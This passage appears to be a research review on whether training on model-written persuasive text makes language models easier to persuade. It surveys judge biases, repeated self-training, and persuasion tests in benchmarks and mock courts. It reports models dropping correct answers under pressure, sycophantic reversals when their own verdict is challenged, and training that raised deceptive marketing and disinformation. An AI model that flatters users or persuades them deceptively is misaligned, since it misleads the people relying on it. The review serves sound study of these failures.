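| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
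| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models chose the model-written version more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. The gap was largest for products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions. But only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and they could state no preference, which may make their figures less comparable with the models'. The researchers describe the human test as preliminary. The film comparison is the weakest of the three because the writing models got only a title and a year, so the two summaries may have differed in content.

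When choosing between two documents, a model with a w of 1.5 picks the favoured kind 60% of the time. The models in this experiment reached or exceeded that rate in every comparison except one, so models could plausibly prefer model-written text this strongly. The effect of this preference on persuasion is less clear, because the human descriptions were also written to promote the item, and the models may have been responding to polish, familiar phrasing or the absence of mistakes.

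Judges may favour some kinds of persuasive wording and penalise others. Hwang and colleagues found that persuasive phrases in a wrong solution still biased judges when they compared two solutions, which is how many judges choose training data. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested labels rather than wording, telling judges that an answer came from an expert, another person, a model or an unknown source. The judges favoured the expert most and the unknown source least. An appeal to authority may therefore have a w above 1. Emotional wording may have a w below 1, because diffusion models acting as judges were more likely to turn against an emotional rewrite than towards it. If a judge were 1.5 times as likely to keep unemotional documents, the emotional share in the illustration would fall from 10% to about 1.5% in five rounds.

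People can also act as the judge, by rating replies or buying what an advertisement sells. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing was appropriate. This suggests that people prefer agreement only slightly, and only in some cases.

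Selecting outputs for measurable success can be less benign. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and on simulated social media a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Repeatedly training a model on the outputs that sell could therefore favour dishonest persuasion in particular, even if the judge doesn't reward dishonesty as such.

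### A shared taste or a preference for one's own writing

If each model favoured only its own writing, a developer could weaken the loop by using another company's model as the judge. Much of the research on judges started from the idea that models favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from those of two other models and people 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it roughly in proportion.

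Style explains part of this preference. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive or humorous style. The judges' preference for their own answers shrank but didn't disappear, so content may matter too.

The AI–AI bias experiments allow a more direct test, because the five models that wrote the descriptions also chose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results for all 25 combinations of writer and judge on each kind of item. If models favoured their own prose, they should have chosen it more often than the writer's general appeal and the judge's general leaning would predict.

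Żatuchin found no clear sign that models especially favor their own text. Across the three kinds of item, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would have detected a true preference of five points about 97% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. The judges' shared preference for model-written text was far stronger. For products, each of the five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

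The judges in the reanalysis were also erratic. In the runs that recorded positions, the order of the two texts decided the judges' choices on a median of 40% of the items. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times out of ten. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect of position, but it also pulls the results towards 50%, so the judges' underlying preference may be stronger than the figures suggest. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this interest in mind. The results cover only five models, none released after 2024.

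Preferences shared across judge models are a bigger problem for this training loop than preferences specific to one model. Replacing the judge with another company's model would leave most of the selection in place, and text selected by one developer's judge would also score well with the next developer's judge.

However, further training doesn't necessarily strengthen a model's preference for predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared judges before and after the stages that follow pretraining and found no increase in this preference. Length and position did influence the judges more after those stages. When asked which of two stories was more creative, the judges with only pretraining usually preferred an intact story to a scrambled copy, but the further-trained judges did not. A training loop that used the further-trained judges might select for long documents more reliably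 than for persuasive ones.

### Traits under repeated self-training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when models train on their predecessors' output. They fine-tuned a model on a few examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical and emotionally effusive manner. They then had that model answer questions about personal dilemmas, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

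In most runs, the trait held steady or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without growing. In the runs where a trait did grow, small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers also repeated a run in which sycophancy had grown. When they changed only the random seed for the later cycles, sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts. When they also retrained the first model, it did not grow in any attempt.

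The researchers got similar results when the models wrote free-form documents, which are closer to pretraining data. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Amplification also tended to make the models incoherent, with one writing almost nothing but lucky emojis by the end, and a developer would probably notice such a change.

These results fit the selection model, because nothing in the imitation runs favoured the trait. Without a judge, w is 1 and the trait's share stays constant, apart from copying errors. In a different setup, Roe and colleagues introduced such a preference by using DPO, with the latest model's replies marked as better and the original model's as worse. They kept training the same model from one cycle to the next. Superstitious optimism and bliss then grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the text mostly remained coherent. Starting each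 cycle from the original model removed nearly all of this growth.

The DPO runs are the strongest evidence that a small trait can build up over repeated training, but they didn't test sycophancy. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for this buildup because users may keep rewarding agreement. Blank and colleagues found that DPO passes on sycophancy more strongly than imitation does, which makes the buildup more plausible. The experiments were small, though, with 12 test questions for each trait, and no judge chose between persuasive and plain replies.

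### Bias that grows without a judge

A bias can also grow without anyone selecting for it. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In some runs each round continued training the same model, and in others each round restarted from an earlier model. The researchers prompted the model with either the first 30 tokens of a real biography or three complete examples.

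After each round, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to pick the right profession from two options. The table shows the typical accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies within a profession (the root mean square across professions). Human-only training ran for four more rounds.

| Gap in percentage points, from Proskurina and colleagues | Human text only | Same model, real openings | Same model, full examples | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, full examples |
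|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first training on human text | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Round 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Round 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| Round 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Round 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| Round 5 | | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Repeated training alone is unlikely to have caused the increase, because the gap in the human-only column stayed at or below its starting point. In all four runs with model-written text, the gap rose in the first round. Some stereotypes grew much stronger. When the same model kept training with real openings, it went from being 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones to 43 points better.

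The evidence for steady growth over the rounds is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first round, and the later changes were uneven. In one run the gap rose to 18.8 points and then returned almost to where it began. This drop may not have been a recovery, since by the fifth round the model did little better than guessing on general knowledge questions. The gaps for individual professions also varied widely. In the run with the nurses, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's in a single round.

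Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the knowledge score of the model with real openings hardly moved (42.1 to 42.0) while its gap rose by nearly three points. After four further rounds its knowledge score had fallen to 33.8, but the score fell almost as far, to 34.6, with human text alone. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from training repeatedly on a small collection of biographies. A change in resistance to persuasion could also occur before general benchmarks show any decline.

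An experiment on reasoning shortcuts gives less cause for concern. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when the two sentences share the same words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model using this shortcut will answer that it does. A model that judges arguments by their confident tone would make a similar mistake.

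The researchers trained one Llama-2-7B model to do the task and another to write new examples of it, then trained the first model further on up to 73,080 of these examples. They expected its score to rise on ordinary questions and fall on HANS, a test designed to detect use of the shortcut. To see whether the model's earlier training mattered, they repeated this from six starting points, ranging from no task training to training on 391,722 human-written examples.

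The expected pattern appeared clearly at only one starting point, the model trained on 20,000 human examples. The most thoroughly trained model also did worse on HANS, but its score didn't fall steadily. Further training on human examples usually helped more, or hurt less, than training on model-written ones, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had predicted.

Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set of model-written examples in which the second sentence always followed from the first when the two shared all their words. Training on that set drove accuracy on the trick questions towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut if the shortcut always works in the data, but it was only slightly more reliable in the ordinary synthetic examples than in the human-written ones. The persuasive equivalent would be a training set in which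 every confident or moving argument is also correct. A judge that kept only confident-sounding correct answers could produce a similar set. They tested a single round without such a judge, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from repeated selection.

### How much human text is enough

Human text is the usual remedy for collapse, but how developers add it matters. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data doesn't seem to be enough, but *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data limits how far the model can drift.

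The last two findings are compatible, because a limit on drift can still allow a lot of it. In the selection illustration, including one tenth original text keeps the persuasive share below 100%, but that share still rises from 10% to 74%. Ferbach and colleagues proved something similar for their general model. When each round includes real data, the output stays within a bounded distance of the original but scores higher with the judge than the original did.

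Accumulation has the same weakness. If the developer in the illustration keeps the original data and adds an equally large selected batch in each round, the persuasive share reaches about 17% after five rounds. That is much lower than 46%, but the share keeps rising because each new batch is more persuasive than the typical output of the model that wrote it, and the original data becomes a smaller part of the total.

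Another remedy for collapse could make selection worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* mentions filters that check synthetic text and discard poor examples. Because such a filter judges the text, it may favour a style as well as remove errors. This is less likely if the filter checks facts or runs code than if it uses a model to choose the better text.

Proskurina and colleagues' runs are another reason not to rely on the proportion of human text alone. In runs where each biography opened with 30 tokens of real text, people had written nearly half of the average biography, yet the gap between men and women still grew. The openings were the same in every round, and the model wrote the rest. Similarly, human-written sales pitches with model-written reactions would do little to preserve human scepticism.

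New human-written text is also getting harder to identify because models now write or edit so many new web pages. A developer who adds a recent web crawl to each training round is also adding some output from other models, which judges with similar preferences may already have shaped. Archives from before 2022 avoid this problem, but they lack the scams, products and arguments that have appeared since.

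## Tests of existing models

Models released in 2026 have probably trained on more model-written text than models released in 2023. If this training made models much easier to persuade, newer models should do worse on tests of resistance to persuasion. Some newer versions of small open models do, but the largest recent models usually resist better than small ones.

### Newer versions of three small models

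The best evidence of a decline comes from DuET-PD, a two-way test by Tan and colleagues. They collected multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety, and used half for testing and half for training. GPT-4o-mini picked the most plausible wrong answer to each question and wrote most of the appeals, for both wrong and right answers.

Every message began by stating that a particular answer was correct. One version ended there. Each of the other six added evidence, logic, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, a hopeful appeal, or an appeal to fear, guilt or anger. After each of the three messages, the researchers asked the model the question again, and left that check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect the next turn.

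The table shows results after three messages, averaged over all seven kinds. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with corrections counted as sound appeals and misleading arguments as unsound ones.

| Model, from Tan and colleagues | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | d′ | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | d′ |
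|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0.47 | 90.5% | 80.6% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (newer) | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% | 67.8% | 0.57 | 32.8% | 44.1% | −0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (newer) | 97.6% | 89.7% | 0.72 | 65.8% | 75.1% | −0.27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 88.0% | 73.3% | 0.55 | 28.1% | 45.6% | −0.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (newer) | 94.5% | 83.1% | 0.64 | 47.8% | 66.5% | −0.48 |
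| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 1.02 | 26.3% | 12.5% | 0.52 |

The newer version abandoned more right answers in all six comparisons, but it also corrected more wrong answers in five of them. The newer Qwen and Mistral models were about as good as the older ones, or slightly better, at telling corrections from misleading arguments (d′), but they accepted both more readily, with the criterion moving by 0.4 to 0.9 towards acceptance.

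Llama is the exception. On safety questions, its d′ fell from 0.45 to −1.00 while its criterion hardly moved, which looks like a real loss of discrimination. A negative d′ means that the model gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because a model receives corrections only on questions it got wrong, and some of those wrong answers may be hard to change.

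Tan and colleagues suggest that preference training made the newer versions more agreeable, but they did not test this. The versions in each pair came out only months apart, when the share of AI text on the web was growing by less than five percentage points a year, so web text alone is unlikely to have caused such large changes. The text that developers generated for training could have changed much more in that time.

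GPT-4o was only 27% accurate on knowledge questions after misleading persuasion. This is the paper's most quoted figure, but it makes the model look easier to persuade than it was, because it includes questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly before the persuasion. The flip rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly.

### Simple assertion often works as well as argument

The seven small open models in the test gave up 76% of their right answers when the user just repeated a wrong answer. They gave up 73% after logical arguments and 66% after emotional appeals. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together gave up 32% after repetition, 41% after evidence and about 34% after emotional appeals. The arguments themselves seem to have had some effect on the larger models, whereas the small ones mostly changed their answers because they were contradicted.

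The hypothesis concerns persuasive text in particular. If training on such text had made the newer versions easier to persuade, their resistance should have fallen more against emotional or elaborate appeals than against bare assertion. Tan and colleagues pool the open models when they compare kinds of appeal, so their results don't show whether this happened. Splitting the same data by model would test this with little extra work.

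Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 56 claims with no agreed answer. They checked a model's position before an argument, just after it, and again after eight unrelated questions. Llama-3.1-8B changed its position and kept the new one in 87% of baseline trials, which used no persuasive tactic, and in 66% to 81% of trials that used one. The tactics raised the share for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, from 52% to between 63% and 69%.

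GPT-4.1 nano also returned to its initial position in a fifth or more of all trials, so a test that stops right after the argument overstates lasting change. A model's susceptibility did not reliably predict how much persuasion changed its behaviour in a later, unrelated task. This fits the gap between models' statements about false notices and their actions in response to them.

### Training on both kinds of appeal

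Tan and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B a better judge through preference training. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refutation of each misleading appeal and a reply agreeing with each correct one. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama to favour these replies over its original ones, and right answers over wrong ones. They trained one version only to resist misleading appeals and another, which they call Holistic DPO, on both kinds of appeal. They also tried prompting Llama, without the DPO training, to weigh evidence carefully.

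| Llama-3.1-8B, from Tan and colleagues | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: abandoned | Safety: corrected | Safety: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained on both | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

The resist-only version resisted persuasion indiscriminately. On knowledge questions its d′ was 0.44, compared with 0.41 before training, so almost all of the change was in response bias. The version trained on both kinds improved much more on safety questions, where its d′ rose from −1.00 to about 1.6. On knowledge questions its d′ rose only from 0.41 to 0.62, and it still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers.

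A likely reason for the difference is that the wording of a safety question often reveals which answer is safe. A model can learn to prefer safe answers in general, and the trained model's accuracy before any persuasion did rise from 72% to 89%. Questions about chemistry or law offer no similar shortcut, so the model has to know something about the subject. The test also used the same seven kinds of appeal as the training. Still, model-written persuasive text paired with suitable replies made a model a better judge, as it did in the balanced training that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues devised.

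### Larger models and models that reason

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, by having one model try to persuade another. On factual questions that the target had first answered correctly, weaker targets were persuaded more often. The persuader's strength made much less difference.

The most useful comparison is between the same model with and without written reasoning, which some of the models can turn on or off before they answer. Turning reasoning on in the target lowered the persuasion rate on factual questions by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also shared its reasoning. The target's weights were the same in both modes, so training data can't explain the difference. Newer models reason more often than older ones, which could hide a harmful effect of their training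 data.

A model that resists persuasion in this way may not be following the argument closely. In a further test, the persuader succeeded 46% of the time, and sharing its reasoning raised this to 66%. Meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62%, and repeating the conclusion over and over raised it to 71%. Reasoning that another model had written about the same question lowered it to 32%, so content had some effect too. Appeals unrelated to correctness can also sway models that grade other models' answers.

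Larger models are not always harder to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, arguing for the wrong answer over four turns. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, resisted persuasion in 3.5% of cases. But Qwen2.5-7B resisted in 49% of cases, compared with 33% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger. The researchers suggest that more extensive preference training may have made the larger model more agreeable.

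Most of that reversal comes from hate speech, where the smaller Qwen model resisted persuasion in 61% of cases and the larger one in 20%. On general knowledge the larger model did slightly better, 61% to 58%. When Huang and colleagues asked the smaller model to state its confidence along with each answer, its resistance on hate speech fell from 61% to 5%. Whether a statement is hateful is often a matter of judgement, so changing an answer about it may be less of a failure than changing an answer about a fact.

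Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which it had given in. Mistral 7B's resistance rose from 36% to 79%, but Llama-3.3-70B's rose only from 13.1% to 13.7%. The test included no sound appeals, so Mistral may simply have learned to resist all appeals. Since similar training affected the two model families so differently, an experiment on a single family could easily give the wrong answer about models in general.

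### More recent models

Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15 real appeals in which the human judges had disagreed. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the central legal question. It was then given an argument for the other side, written by GPT-5.1. This happened either in a fresh conversation or in one that included the model's earlier decision.

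| Judge, from Suttle and Lillis | Changed decision, fresh conversation | Changed decision, own decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
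| Magistral Small, reasoning | 86% | 92% |

The large closed models were hard to persuade in a fresh conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7% could be ordinary variation between runs, since it gave its less common verdict about 8% of the time when it saw no arguments. The models' resistance is strong evidence that the growth of model-written text has not made every new model easy to persuade. It is weaker evidence that they have good judgement, because each side of these cases had convinced experienced judges.

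Given the same facts and the same argument, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. How often a model changes its decision in one kind of conversation can therefore be a poor guide to how often it does so in another.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports similar results for models released in 2026. In two of its three sets of results, persuasion by Gemini 3.1 had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a clear positive effect on the smaller Gemma 4-31B and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the third set, however, Gemini 3.1 had no effect on GPT-5.4 Mini and a negative effect on Gemma. GPT-5.4 influenced GPT-5.4 Mini in all three sets.

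### Sympathy in court

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Depending on the version, the defendant either showed remorse and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. The precedent also varied, supporting either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, which was whether his help had to be aimed specifically at the crimes.

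The human judges were more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o, which the researchers ran 25 times in each of the four conditions, followed precedent and showed no significant response to sympathy. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. GPT-4o's decisions still did not differ significantly between the two defendants when the researchers told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too.

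Posner and Saran repeated the test on several later models, and the result didn't hold for all of them. Gemini 3 Pro also ignored sympathy, but Llama 4 Scout responded to it, and GPT-4.1 did so at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to the sympathetic defendant at one setting. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o missed subtle cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful because the details about the defendant's character were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

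Law students in an earlier study had also put precedent before sympathy, so the models behaved more like students than like judges. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that the models were worse judges. If the aim is resistance to persuasion, though, we would want models to ignore irrelevant appeals, whether or not that is a good way to decide cases.

### Statements to a jury

Emotional statements changed some verdicts in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), but often against the defendant. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, two contrasting defendants for each, and a statement in which each defendant sought sympathy, offered a justification or expressed remorse. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played jurors with different political views and decided each case with and without the statement.

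Depending on the model, the statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, as measured on a 15-point severity scale. Gemini 3 Flash shifted the most toward leniency, by 0.55 points, and Qwen3 shifted the most toward harshness, by 0.59. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt, or decided that a moving speech didn't outweigh the evidence.

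Some of the changes may be random variation between runs. GPT-5.5, for example, became more lenient in 8.8% of cases and harsher in 9.0%. A more consistent effect was that most models gave defendants more credit for a statement when their background suited the juror's politics, as Wu notes human jurors often do. This resembles persuasion by shared identity more than by emotion, but the instructions encouraged it by giving each juror a political profile.

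### Arguments from two sides

Suttle and Lillis gave judge models an argument from each side, and found that which model wrote each argument affected the verdicts in all 20 set-ups. They used four models as advocates and assigned them to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the choice of advocate made no difference. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

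A judge can score as hard to persuade on this test because it has a view of its own or because it can't tell the arguments apart. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which was at the bottom of that range, was close to guessing. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict 58% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Legal content had some influence on the judge models. Advocates given a summary of the real case's arguments beat copies of themselves without one in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. It is less clear how well the judge models assessed the quality of arguments. Two law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive advocate.

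Differences between these tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between the legal studies. Posner and Saran varied a legally irrelevant detail, and the model had a precedent to follow. Wu added a speech that mixed emotion with possible defences and admissions, and asked for the view of a layperson with a political outlook. Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of whole arguments in cases with no settled answer. A model could ignore sympathy in the first task and respond to argument in the third without inconsistency. None of the three studies measured whether emotional wording can override a sound opposing argument, which would test the hypothesis more directly.

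### Whether persuasive models are easy to persuade

Training on persuasive text might make a model both better at persuading and easier to persuade. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), reports a link between these two traits. Nine small models played characters, with one trying to convince another that started out sceptical, and Roy measured how far the sceptic's distribution of answers shifted.

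The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and increases the more they differ. It doesn't record the direction of the change, so a model that gives erratic answers could look easy to persuade. Four of the nine models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, which leaves few independent cases.

Other studies don't support a general link between how persuasive a model is and how easily it is persuaded. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), models discussed opinions and misinformation over several turns. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did well at both persuading and resisting persuasion. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helped with both. In the later money-raising tournaments, skill at asking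 for money had little correlation with skill at holding on to it.

Even if models that persuade well were reliably easier to persuade, that wouldn't show that learning to persuade was the cause. Training a model to be lively and agreeable in conversation might make it both more persuasive and easier to persuade, even if it was trained on no more persuasive text than other models.

### Why these comparisons can't identify a cause

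The tests differ too much to show a trend by model release date. In DuET-PD, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 90% of its right answers to knowledge questions. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it abandoned 42% of its answers to general-knowledge questions, but those tests used only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, which were probably much easier. A newer model could therefore seem more resistant only because its test was easier.

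Two versions of a model compared in the same test usually differ in several ways. The developer may have changed the size, the pretraining documents, the replies used for fine-tuning, the preference training and the amount of reasoning, and any of these can affect resistance to persuasion. In Olmo 3, preference training alone more than doubled the share of answers that the model abandoned. A similar change could explain the results for the newer Qwen and Mistral versions in DuET-PD, even if persuasive text contributed nothing.

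The same problem weakens the evidence against the hypothesis. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may resist one-sided arguments because they are large, reason before answering and have had better training in how to respond to pressure. They might resist even more if they had been trained on less model-written persuasive text. Their results rule out only an effect so strong that nothing else can offset it.

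Developers rarely disclose how much of their training text was written by models. If they did, researchers could check whether that share correlates with flip rates. They would still struggle to isolate the effect of persuasive text, because each model has only a few versions and several things change from one version to the next.
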